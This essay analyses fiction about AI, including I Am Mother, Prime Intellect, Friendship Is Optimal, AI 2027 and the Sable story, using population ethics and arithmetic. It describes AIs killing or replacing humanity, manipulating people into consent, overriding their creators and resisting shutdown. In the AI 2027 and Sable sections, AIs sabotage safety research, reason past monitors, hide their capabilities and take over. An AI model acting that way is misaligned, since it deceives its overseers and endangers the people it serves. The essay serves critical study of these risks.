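Philosophers have discussed this question mostly in connection with farm animals. Singer (2011) starts from a Victorian defence of eating bacon in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*. On this view, farmers kill pigs, but there would be hardly any pigs without the demand for bacon, so the pleasant life of each new pig makes up for the loss of the one it replaces. Singer calls this the replaceability argument.

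Whether replacing people can be justified depends partly on whether creating happy people (or pigs) is as good as making existing ones happy. On what Singer calls the total view, it is, because only the total amount of happiness matters. The prior-existence view counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever one decides. Suppose a machine kills a man with 40 good years ahead of him and creates a woman who will have 80. This is a net gain of 40 good years on the total view, but a loss of 40 on the prior-existence view, because the woman would not have existed otherwise and so her years don't count.

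The total view doesn't clearly support Mother, though it may look like her philosophy. If she killed 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left, they lost 320 billion years of life. If all 63,000 embryos lived to 80, they would live about 5 million years in total. Mother can make up the difference only by counting their descendants, who would need 17 generations, or roughly 500 years, to reach 8 billion even if the population doubled in every generation. But the people she killed would have had descendants too, unless they really were about to die out, so whether the total view supports her depends almost entirely on her forecast of extinction.

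Mother's actions are clearly wrong on the prior-existence view, but Singer finds that view inadequate. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure her child of a disability. A second woman refuses to wait three months before conceiving, although she knows that a child conceived now will have the same disability and one conceived later won't. Most people think both women do wrong. But the second woman's child can't complain, because if she had waited, she would have had a different child and he would never have existed. Explaining what she did wrong seems to require counting the child she could have had.

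Singer nevertheless denies that people are replaceable. A person can want to go on living, unlike a creature with no idea of its own future, so for a person "death inflicts a loss for which the birth of another is insufficient compensation". This argument would protect the girl who failed the exam, since a seven-year-old has plans, but not newborn babies. Singer accepts that if animals are replaceable, humans at a similar mental level are too.

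The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's wish to live, the preferences of new people created to replace him should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answers that creating a preference and then satisfying it is no gain. People don't make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water. He compares a new preference to a debt, which satisfying the preference only cancels.

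McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, thinks this answer fails. If satisfying a desire only cancels a debt, getting what we want can never make our lives better than neutral, and since everyone dies with some desires unmet, no life would be worth living. Singer had seen this problem and added a second kind of value, found in things like love, knowledge and pleasure, which makes it good for happy people to exist. McMahan replies that once the happiness of new people counts, enough of it could outweigh one person's wish to live.

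McMahan also questions what Parfit's case proves. The second woman will have one child whatever she does, while replacing somebody means creating a person who would otherwise not exist. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a person who will live to 60. Both add 60 years of life, but he finds it hard to believe the reasons for them are equally strong.

### Killing a few to create many

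Giving extra weight to people who already exist doesn't rule out killing and replacing them, because a machine with enough embryos and enough time can create enough new people to offset any fixed weight. Suppose a year of an existing person's life counts 100 times as much as a year in the life of someone not yet created. Killing a man with 40 years left then loses the equivalent of 4,000 years of new life, and creating 51 people who live to 80 makes up for it.

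McMahan concludes that only a limit on what one may do to people will stop this, and proposes a constraint against killing anyone who hasn't made themselves liable to be killed, for instance by attacking somebody. Babies could hardly be liable, nor could a girl who did badly in an exam, even if Mother argued that humanity had made itself liable by its wars.

McMahan allows that extreme conditions could override such constraints, and the extinction of humanity would presumably be extreme enough. But the exception would apply only if the killing was necessary, and Mother could have waited.

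Some viewers would object to the comparison because they think the embryos are already people. Travis (2019), in *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix's I Am Mother*, a review for the Christian Research Institute, notes that the film calls them Daughter's "brothers and sisters". Their view makes Mother's case worse. If the embryos were people before the extinction, raising them rescues 63,000 existing people and doesn't replace anybody, and Mother killed about 127,000 people for each one she might rescue.

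### Seeing what Daughter sees

For most of the film, viewers know only what Daughter knows, and most of that comes from Mother. Rose Byrne's gentle voice makes Mother sound trustworthy, and Looper remarks that the games and bedtime stories keep viewers trusting her long after they should have become suspicious. The Sundance Institute's festival note repeats Mother's cover story, that she was designed to repopulate the Earth after humanity's extinction. The note may only be avoiding a spoiler, but it shows how complete the story sounds without the ending.

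The late reveal puts the audience in the position of someone supervised by a machine that knows more than they do. Mother's kindness is poor evidence of whether she is repairing the catastrophe or caused it, since she would be equally kind in either case. Daughter makes progress only when she finds evidence she can check without Mother's help, such as two bullets she can compare.

The device also has a drawback, because viewers hear Mother's reasons only near the end, when Daughter is holding her brother, robots surround the bunker, and nobody has time to ask why she didn't wait. VIKI's argument in *I, Robot* is cruder, but Spooner can hear it and object. Frame Rated's review *I Am Mother (2019)* describes the film as overburdened by its twists, and Dan Slevin of RNZ (2019) thinks the execution falls short of the ideas.

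Some of the twists also conflict with each other. Looper infers that Mother planned the woman's arrival as part of the exam, and that she may have grown the woman from an embryo, as she did Daughter. This is possible, because a child born just after the extinction would now be about 38, and Daughter never learns what happened to the first girl. But Mother interrogates the woman about other survivors as if she needed to know. If Mother had been watching the woman for decades, she should have known that the woman lived alone.

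Daughter at first seems to have beaten Mother, as somebody beats the machine in most films of this kind. But Mother has thousands of other bodies, and she has been trying to produce a person fit to raise the rest of the new humanity. Looper calls the ending "far from" empowering because Daughter is carrying out Mother's plan. In Mother's favor, she does hand over the bunker, whereas Colossus never hands over anything. But her robots are still outside, and she could take the bunker back whenever Daughter disappointed her.

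The ending can make the plan look better than it is. In the online discussion *I Am Mother (2019)*, one viewer calls Mother a genocidal monster but a fairly beneficent one, and finds the film a "terrifying and seductive fantasy". It is seductive partly because viewers get to know Daughter and her brother but none of the billions who died.

### Where Mother's goal came from

The review site Wherever I Look advises viewers who want a full backstory to skip the film. The largest omission is how Mother came to want a better humanity. No character says who built her, what her builders told her to do, or how one AI came to control every robot. The Cinemaholic's *Netflix's I Am Mother Ending, Explained* concludes that Mother built the bunker and stocked the embryos herself.

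A shortage of space or food can't explain the killing. The bunker has rows of empty beds, and in the script Daughter offers to take in the people from the mine because there is plenty of food.

The only evidence that Mother's makers ordered her to care for humanity is a remark she makes while trying to calm a frightened woman. If they did give that order, much of the fault lies in the order itself, which left her free to take "humanity" to mean the species. But she may have chosen the goal herself, in which case even perfectly worded instructions might not have saved her makers.

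## Prime Intellect and Friendship Is Optimal: everyone moved into a computer

In two online novels, machines move everyone into a new world inside a computer. Unlike Mother, which replaces people to keep humanity going, these machines keep the existing people, or at least claim to. Roger Williams, a programmer, wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer known as Iceman, is fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*.

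### The patient in room 108

In Williams's novel, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds thinking machines that obey Asimov's Three Laws. At a public demonstration, an early model says that machines like itself don't compete with humans for resources. A reporter points out that it uses energy and asks what would happen if it did compete. The machine recites the First Law in reply. This barely answers the question, because the law forbids the machine to harm people but doesn't specify how much of the world it must leave to them.

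Lawrence's most advanced machine, Prime Intellect, faces being shut down because he won't let the military use it. It looks for a discovery that might save it, and works out from test data how to move matter at will. Lawrence hurriedly adds rules to the First Law. One forbids Prime Intellect to change a person's position, composition or any other characteristic without permission. Another forbids it to read people's minds to understand or predict what they will do. The software accepts both but rejects a rule against using technology on a person's surroundings without permission, because Prime Intellect is already saving a patient in a nearby hospital.

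The patient, Caroline Hubert, is 106 and has tumours in every organ, and a morphine overdose has just stopped her heart. Prime Intellect restarts it, takes out the morphine molecule by molecule and then removes the cancer. It doesn't ask her, although it has accepted the rule about permission. Lawrence ranked breaking that rule as second in severity to causing a death, so Prime Intellect evidently puts saving her life above getting her permission.

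Doctors treat unconscious patients on much the same principle, but their exception ends when the patient wakes up. Prime Intellect looks up Caroline's remaining symptoms in a medical encyclopaedia and learns that she is old, and that the same thing will happen to everybody unless something stops it. If old age counts as an emergency, humanity is always in one.

Treating Caroline also gives Prime Intellect a reason to grow. It can't watch over her and study medicine at once, so it copies its circuits into a spare silicon crystal, making a machine nearly ten times as powerful. It soon replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with something safer, which gets rid of nuclear weapons. A general it has teleported across the site says it makes Colossus look like a pocket calculator. Lawrence considers tripping the circuit breakers in the basement while that might still work, but he loves what he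 has made and can't do it.

### A cheaper universe

Prime Intellect then replaces the physical universe with a simulation called Cyberspace, on its own initiative and against Lawrence's wishes. The characters call this the Change. The fan-written TV Tropes page *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* gives the motive as preventing anyone from coming to harm. People are easier to protect in a simulation. Caroline, young again and dissatisfied, joins the Death Jockeys, who arrange violent deaths for themselves as a pastime, and Prime Intellect revives her within a moment each time.

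Cyberspace also takes less computation to run, because it leaves out details that nobody is likely to notice. In a physical room, light spreads slightly as it passes the edge of a door. A character explains that Prime Intellect calculates light by ray tracing, a method from computer graphics, and leaves out this spreading unless somebody asks for it.

After the Change, each person needs fewer resources to live, but over nearly six hundred years the population grows until it has used up what was saved. People come to outnumber the inhabitants of four hundred alien worlds, and Lawrence tells Caroline that there aren't enough resources left to undo the Change. She suggests that there might have been enough a few centuries earlier.

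The Change also replaces many small risks with one large one. Copies of Prime Intellect can restart one another after a crash, but nothing can restart the top copy, and Lawrence has never been sure that it is stable. A software fault could now end everybody's life at once. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel, Williams doubts that even a machine this powerful could avoid every mistake. In another of his stories, "Passages in the Void", friendly machines cause human extinction by mistake.

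### Through friendship and ponies

*Friendship Is Optimal* begins with the toy company Hasbro commissioning an online game from Hofvarpnir Studios, according to TV Tropes. Hanna, a leading AI expert who runs the studio, builds an AI version of Princess Celestia from the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The basic drive of this AI, called CelestAI, is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, with their consent.

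The first half of the instruction tells CelestAI to give people what they care about, which could include danger and hard work, so she needn't lock up the kitchen knives as the humanoids did. The second half is a product requirement for a game, but she turns it into a rule about how everyone must live. She can do most for people when she controls their surroundings completely, which is possible only inside the game, so she offers to upload them to live there as ponies. More computing power lets her satisfy more values for longer, so she converts the Earth, and then other planets, into processors.

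A.L.I.E. started a war because nothing in her command ruled it out. CelestAI obeys two limits on her methods, at least to the letter, but the Earth still disappears because neither limit covers it.

### What a body costs

A simulated person needs a computer that can run a mind and convincingly simulate the air, water, farmland and ground that a physical person needs.

The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, or 750 billion tonnes for each of 8 billion people. Nobody knows how large a computer an uploaded person would need, but suppose one tonne is enough, and a sealed habitat for one person, with its own air and crops, weighs a million tonnes, roughly as much as three Empire State Buildings.

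| How people live | Tonnes per person | People the Earth's mass could support |
|---|---|---|
| On the planet as it is | 750 billion | 8 billion |
| In sealed habitats | 1 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| In a simulation | 1 | 6 × 10²¹ |

On these figures, a machine trying to maximize the number of human lives would have a strong reason to prefer uploads, because physical people need far more resources. But it could give everyone now alive a habitat using one part in 750,000 of the planet and keep the rest for its computers. Lack of space therefore doesn't force it to upload anybody, though the people in the habitats would lose the Earth, much as Colossus's islanders lost the Isle of Wight.

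Each habitat uses matter that could run a million simulated people. A machine that follows Singer's total view, which counts possible people too, therefore has a reason to oppose every habitat. If it counts only the people who already exist, it can easily spare the matter, because the 8 billion would still share nearly a whole planet's computing power.

Uploading also doesn't end the shortage if the population keeps growing. Going from 8 billion people to the 6 × 10²¹ that would fill a fully converted Earth takes fewer than 40 doublings, which would take just under a thousand years if the population doubled every 25 years. Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass, but converting it as well would add only about two more centuries.

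Williams makes a similar point about immortal people. If they keep growing, by having children or enlarging their minds, they must sometimes "un-grow" or they will run out of room. He suggests they might gradually forget things, which he expects them to dislike.

### Survivor or copy?

If uploading kills people and makes copies of them, CelestAI has ended humanity as surely as Mother did.

Prime Intellect assumes that a person is a mind. Some people in Cyberspace have turned themselves into animals or given up their bodies, and it still counts them as human. On this view, an upload with a woman's memories, character and plans is that woman. Derek Parfit, who devised the case of the two mothers, argued that this kind of continuity is what matters in survival, whether or not the result is strictly the same person.

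People who object to uploading usually imagine that the machine scans the woman without hurting her and starts the upload while she is still sitting in the chair. She would be unlikely to agree to be killed because the upload was safe in the computer. If the scan had killed her, she couldn't have objected, but it is hard to see how her death would have made the upload any more her. A defender of uploading can reply that a life may branch and that both women are continuations of the one who sat down, but the one in the chair would still die.

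This is less of a problem in Williams's novel. *Technical Background* explains that he assumed the universe is itself a big computer. Caroline's body was therefore already a kind of computation before the Change, and Prime Intellect only rewrites it. Iceman's characters start out as ordinary flesh, so they take a bigger risk.

Someone unsure whether they would survive uploading might still accept the risk. Suppose they have 40 years left to live and an upload would last 10,000. Uploading gives them more expected years of life if they think their chance of surviving it is above 0.4 per cent (40 ÷ 10,000).

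Observing the first volunteers can't show whether uploading preserves a person or only makes a copy, because in both cases the upload would remember agreeing to the procedure and report that it worked. If everyone uploads and the process only makes copies, everyone will have died and the copies won't know it.

### Consent when a machine wants a yes

CelestAI needs people's consent to upload them, so every refusal stands in the way of her goal. She knows a great deal about psychology and thinks far faster than any human. According to TV Tropes, she can arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload, however reluctant they were at first. The page cites her manipulation of the character Lars as an example.

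The rule favours her because she can repeat the offer after every refusal, and he can't take back an acceptance. Suppose she asks a man every day, and each time he has a 1 per cent chance of saying yes, perhaps because he is lonely or ill that day. The chance that he is still refusing after a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3 per cent.

CelestAI may not need to persuade most people directly. Imagine a village of a hundred in which she has convinced only one woman, who will upload whatever the others do. The woman's best friend will go only if one person has already gone, the baker if two have, the doctor if three have, and so on. Once the first woman leaves, all the others follow. Each of them has consented, but the other 99 would have stayed if she had.

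A fan story by Defoloce, *Always Say No*, takes place after most people have gone and civilisation has all but collapsed. According to TV Tropes, its hero, a former soldier called Greg, helps CelestAI reach people who are now willing to upload. It is hard to tell whether they have come to want life as a pony or are willing because they have no hospital left to go to.

The rule that Prime Intellect rejected would have helped against CelestAI. Lawrence wanted to forbid any use of technology on a person's surroundings without permission, and CelestAI gets people's consent largely by changing their surroundings. But his wording was too broad. It would have stopped an ambulance, and since everyone shares the same surroundings, any neighbour could have vetoed almost anything. A narrower rule might forbid the machine to make life outside the computer worse to get people to move in. It could also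 limit how often the machine may ask for consent, and let people talk to an adviser the machine doesn't control.

Persuasion is sometimes justified. A doctor may press a frightened patient to have an operation, and if uploading really does save lives, a machine should tell a dying man about it. But persuasion is wrong when the persuader has first removed the alternatives, as a doctor would by closing the other hospitals.

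### Who counts as human

Prime Intellect finds four hundred inhabited worlds and shuts all of them down. Lawrence insists that they are only inactive. When Caroline asks how likely they are to become active again, he says "Not much", and she calls them dead. Lawrence explains that Prime Intellect acted because the aliens might one day learn to do the same to humanity, a very small risk of a very great harm. His definition of "human" leaves out aliens and animals, so Prime Intellect has no reason not to stop them.

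Even a very small concern for aliens could have changed the result. Suppose each world has as many inhabitants as Earth, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the aliens would destroy humanity. On average, shutting them down saves a thousandth of one world's population and sacrifices the populations of 400 worlds. If an alien's life had counted for more than 1/400,000 of a human's, Prime Intellect would have had to leave the aliens alone.

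CelestAI seems to treat other species similarly. TV Tropes raises the question of what intelligent species had to endure while she harvested their planets' resources.

Prime Intellect counts anyone who started out in a human body as human, even after they become a wolf or a disembodied mind, as long as they keep having desires and asking for things. Caroline objects that this is circular, because the Laws specify what Prime Intellect must do for humans, and it counts as human whoever it does those things for.

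The hardest people for Prime Intellect to classify as human are those who have asked it to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and now do nothing else. It still counts them as human, but it has doubts. Lawrence's rule about reading minds means it isn't allowed to work out for itself which neurons to stimulate, but it has to obey anyone who names them. Caroline's former nurse, AnneMarie, had stolen her painkillers, and ended up in this state after Caroline took revenge.

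Lawrence can see those doubts as a number on an old television. Prime Intellect divides the harm an action would do by the harm of not acting, and it must act when the result falls below one. For reversing the Change, the number fell from 37 to about 12 after AnneMarie's case, and it stands at 4.6 when Caroline arrives. She tells Prime Intellect that people who fall into permanent pleasure never come back, that in an endless life everyone will eventually fall into it, and that the Change will therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. The number drops to 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees, and it drops to 1.002. He then asks Prime Intellect to stimulate his pleasure centre. The number reaches 0.999, and the simulated world breaks up.

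Caroline's argument is weaker than its effect suggests. If 1 per cent of the remaining people succumbed every century, half would be gone after about 69 centuries, and she would eventually be right. But the people who remain have resisted so far, so the risk may fall over time. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every century, no more than 2 per cent of people would ever succumb (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Lawrence's agreement adds no evidence. And since there aren't enough resources to restore the old universe, acting on her argument may kill everyone now alive, even though most of them might never have succumbed.

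In *Friendship Is Optimal*, CelestAI persuades people to move into her computer. Caroline, in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, convinces the computer to let people go. Both characters win their arguments, but this doesn't show that either of them was right.

### Horror or good luck

According to TV Tropes, some readers of *Friendship Is Optimal* had to be told that it was meant as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. Their mistake is understandable, because CelestAI does try to give her ponies what they value. Other species and the people who stay behind suffer most.

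A post also called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the Eldraeverse science fiction setting, takes a middle view. It considers humanity extraordinarily lucky compared with everyone else who might try to build such a machine, since most people survive as recognisable minds with their values satisfied, but it would prefer tighter rules on consent. That verdict is reasonable if the alternative is a worse machine, though it doesn't show that the ending is good.

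Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* divides opinion partly because of its graphic sex and violence. Samuel calls it excellent "big picture" science fiction in a review but warns faint-hearted readers away. In the last chapter, the two main characters, Lawrence and Caroline, wake up on an empty Earth, apparently mortal, and have to work to stay alive. Lawrence says that most people were glad to be rid of pain and death, and he and Caroline were among the unhappiest people in Cyberspace. This makes it harder to read the ending as a happy escape from a world in which nothing matters.

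Williams says he has no wish to join them. He likes technology, and when he wrote the novel he didn't really agree with its depressing conclusion that technology can't fulfil people, though he thinks the question is worth asking. He even calls the novel a best-case scenario for the end of humanity's exponential growth, because people are filling the world with things they have built and running out of room.

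In his essay on the Singularity, Williams also suggests that the couple may still be in Cyberspace. Prime Intellect may have learned that it can't rely on what people think they need, and given them hardship for their own good. That would make the ending much less of an escape. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams says a planned sequel starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace.

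Williams puts most of the blame on Lawrence, for building a machine that wouldn't let him repair it and for not stopping it when he might have. He also faults the Three Laws, which mix up short-term tasks with the machine's basic purpose and give it no real ethics. Iceman's CelestAI has a clear basic purpose, so separating purpose from tasks would not have been enough. Hanna also needed to give CelestAI a better purpose, or have a way to change it later.

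*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a blog post apparently by Iceman, argues that no real AI looks like CelestAI. None of the systems of that time had a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome and whose score the machine tries to maximize. That is a good reason not to treat the story as a forecast, but the story's problem with consent doesn't depend on a utility function. A salesman on commission also has a reason to keep asking until people give in, though he is less persuasive than CelestAI and has far less power.

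## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: researchers' own stories

CelestAI takes the Earth apart, but she wants the people who lived on it to be satisfied. In two stories that AI researchers published in 2025, the machines have no such wish, and people die because they are in the way. Both stories are *scenario fiction*, which forecasters or researchers write to show how a future might unfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025) published the first, *AI 2027*, online in April. The second is in the middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, that came out in September.

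### The race ending

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses a series of AIs to speed up its research, with a Chinese rival close behind. A document called the Spec lists the goals and rules the AIs should follow. But their training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and often fails to distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. By September 2027 the latest model, Agent-4, wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and stay switched on. It cares about people's preferences about as much as most people care about insects' preferences.

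Even a perfect Spec might not have prevented this problem, because Agent-4 never adopted the one its makers wrote. The fault was in the machine's own values, as with the shelter computer that preferred quiet.

OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research and thinking about takeovers. A committee of company and government officials still votes 6–4 to keep using it, because China is only two months behind. (In the scenario's other ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down.) Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving officials excellent advice. In 2029, it and its Chinese counterpart offer to end an arms race by letting a joint successor, Consensus-1, replace them both.

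Consensus-1 is supposed to be a protective AI that wants America, China and everyone else to flourish, but the two AIs that built it designed it to serve their own aims. It still cures most diseases and ends poverty, and it waits a long time before turning on people because waiting makes success more certain. Its good behaviour is therefore no better evidence that it cares about people than Mother's kindness is in *I Am Mother*.

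Meanwhile Consensus-1's factories run out of room. They begin in special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules. By early 2030 they have filled these zones, newer ones around the world and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the places where people live. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build there too, because it has captured governments and the media. It builds around people for about three months, then finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment" and kills almost everyone in a biological attack.

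AI 2027 doesn't say exactly what people are impeding. Most have stopped working and enjoy a generous income and irresistible entertainment. They could hardly stop the factories, so by killing them Consensus-1 seems to gain only the land they occupy and freedom from having to keep it habitable.

Consensus-1 stores scans of its victims' brains for later study or revival. It also breeds human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms, read reports on its research and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives Consensus-1 inherited from Agent-4. Mother also replaced people with others she preferred, but she wanted them to be good rather than to approve of her work.

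### How growth uses up the land

Displacement can begin with an industry too small for most people to notice. Suppose automated industry covers 0.01 per cent of the world's land and doubles its area every year. To cover all the land it has to grow 10,000 times larger, and the number of doublings needed is

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3

so it takes a little over 13 years.

| Years from the start | Share of land covered |
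|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 12 | 41% |
| 13 | 82% |

After ten years, nine-tenths of the land is still free, so someone looking at a map might think there was plenty of time. Starting with a tenth of the area would delay the end by only 3.3 years.

The example assumes that growth does not slow down for lack of materials or energy, or because the factories overheat. It also assumes that industry can use every kind of land and does not move to the sea or into space, and that whoever controls it sets no land aside for people. Finally, it assumes that industry's area grows as fast as its output. If each hectare produced 30 per cent more every year, the area would grow by only about 54 per cent a year and cover the land in 21 years. People would be in trouble well before the last year, because they need farmland.

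The economy's doubling time matters most. Today's economy doubles about every twenty years, and at that pace covering the land would take 266 years. *AI 2027* points out that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully automated economy might reproduce itself as quickly. It estimates that its robot economy would have a doubling time of about a year in 2028, or less if that economy trades with people.

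That is too slow for the ending of AI 2027. If the zones covered 0.01 per cent of the planet at the end of 2028 and doubled once a year, they would cover less than 0.03 per cent fifteen months later. To cover 10 per cent by then, they would have to double every six or seven weeks. AI 2027 suggests that robots might eventually double that fast, because some plants and insects do, but acknowledges that all of this is hard to predict. The shortage of room that dooms people in 2030 therefore depends on one of the scenario's most speculative estimates.

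### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic tests its new AI, Sable, by running it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to solve mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's estimate that a human would need 14,000 years to think as many words as Sable does in that time. Sable's training has taught it to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently. It puts part of its effort into the mathematics and the rest into learning to think better. Eventually it reasons in a way that Galvanic's alarms don't detect, and realises it could get more done without its constraints. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention.

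When Galvanic releases Sable to customers, the copies secretly cooperate. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they steal a copy of the model, acquire money and computers, befriend lonely people and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable still needs people to keep its computers running. AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI that killed everyone in one second, in a society like today's, would probably doom itself as well. Samuel Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would depend on them.

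In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable secretly causes a pandemic and then helps to treat it. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The survivors give Sable nearly all the world's computing power to design cures, while robots replace the dead workers. Sable's patients must think it is devoted to protecting them.

Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It quickly becomes far more intelligent and builds microscopic factories that may double every hour. At that rate, one gram of them would grow to outweigh the Earth in under four days if nothing slowed them down. Heat does slow them, so Sable boils the oceans to cool its reactors. It then turns the planet into computers, factories and space probes.

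Yudkowsky and Soares think such a machine would probably kill people deliberately, but they allow that people might die as a side effect. Rising temperatures could kill them, solar collectors could cover their crops, or a shell of panels around the Sun could block their light.

### Would it leave people a little space?

Both machines later spread through space, and Earth is a tiny part of what they can reach. Why wouldn't they leave it alone?

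Soares answers this in *But why would the AI kill us*, a post about a machine that doesn't care about people. Such a machine can take both the Earth and the Sun, so it doesn't need to choose between them. Living things contain energy it could use, and if it encloses the Sun, the Earth freezes anyway. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, and killing them may be easier than watching them forever. Horses became much rarer after cars were invented, and Soares says the remaining ones survive because some people like horses.

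The energy in living things is the weakest of these reasons. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates how much energy a superintelligence would give up by sparing the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth fills about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so a machine that left a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lose that share of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to.

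People might try to pay for their sunlight instead. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in 6 hours and fifteen buns in 4, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of both, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

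But this compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with Freedonia taking Sylvania's land, which might benefit Freedonia more. A horse can always do some work, but its owner has no commercial reason to feed it if that work is worth less than its hay.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives a more hopeful example of cooperation between unequal species. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. An AI might similarly tolerate people while it needs their help, as Sable does at first, but it would have less reason to do so once it could build better helpers.

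Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guesses in a long reply to Soares that killing everyone would increase a machine's resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people readily spend more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. If a machine gains so little by killing people, a very slight fondness for them, or an equally slight dislike, could decide whether it does.

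Christiano also suggests a stranger kind of trade, in which people who kept control of their AI could simulate machines that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity. They would reward the machines that treat people kindly. A machine that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would then have a selfish reason to be kind.

Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He worries most about a war between rival AIs, in which a delay of a few days could be decisive. A weak AI might also kill people while taking power, for example to carry out threats, as Colossus does. Or an AI might have some particular use for the Earth. Only the last of these reasons applies to Consensus-1. It has no rivals and has already won, so on Christiano's figures it gains almost nothing by killing people, and the ending works only if it has practically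 no concern for them.

In an interview on the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that a machine would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he thinks making it care a little is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to running Windows 11 on a computer for only a small part of the time, which would still require programmers to write the whole operating system.

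The comparison works if somebody has to give AIs concern for humanity on purpose. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that modern AIs might absorb some of that concern from the enormous amounts of human writing they learn from. Most people wouldn't want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, even if they did little to help it, and AIs could feel similarly about humanity. Agent-4 also learned from human writing, but in *AI 2027* its later training wears away whatever good character it had.

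The two sides agree that sparing people would take only a small share of a machine's resources, but disagree about whether slight concern for people could arise by accident. The size of the solar system affects how much concern is enough. If sparing people takes a billionth of what a machine has, the machine only needs to value them slightly more than it values that billionth. Yudkowsky is right, though, that a big solar system doesn't help people if the machine cares nothing for them.

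The machine must also care about the people who already exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version, which he counts as killing us. In *AI 2027*, for example, Consensus-1 has a small preference for human company, but it satisfies this with corgi-like creatures and keeps no humans.

Participants in the debate have not agreed on a probability of extinction. Another participant estimated a 50 per cent chance that a hostile AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that the AI would kill everyone. Together, these estimates imply about a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. The same person later lowered both estimates.

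### Why researchers tell stories

*AI 2027* gives accuracy as its goal and compares itself to the war games that the American military plays about Taiwan. Writing down every step made the researchers notice questions they had missed, and it lets other people check the predictions later. They wrote each period by asking what would happen next, then threw away the whole draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people.

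Their best evidence for the method is a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. It got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT it anticipated American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the new scenario, says a reader who missed the date could have mistaken the 2021 one for a somewhat garbled history. One success is encouraging, but it involved ordinary technical and political developments, which are much easier to foresee than the behaviour of a superintelligence.

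Yudkowsky and Soares defend their story differently. In the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it isn't a prediction, because even plausible steps soon become unlikely in combination. They claim to know only the ending, just as someone can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. But people are sure about chess because they have seen programs win, and nobody has seen a superintelligence take over a world, so confidence in the story's ending has to come from the book's arguments.

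In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander calls the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and objects most to Galvanic's new technique for making Sable much cleverer by adding chips. He thinks the authors invented it to produce the sudden leap in ability that they expect and that more moderate researchers doubt. The computer's sudden awakening in *Colossus* is a similar weakness. The objection is fair, although Alexander is comparing a rival's story with one he worked on. AI in Context's video version replaced the technique with many separate copies of something closer to a current AI, which suggests that the story could work without it.

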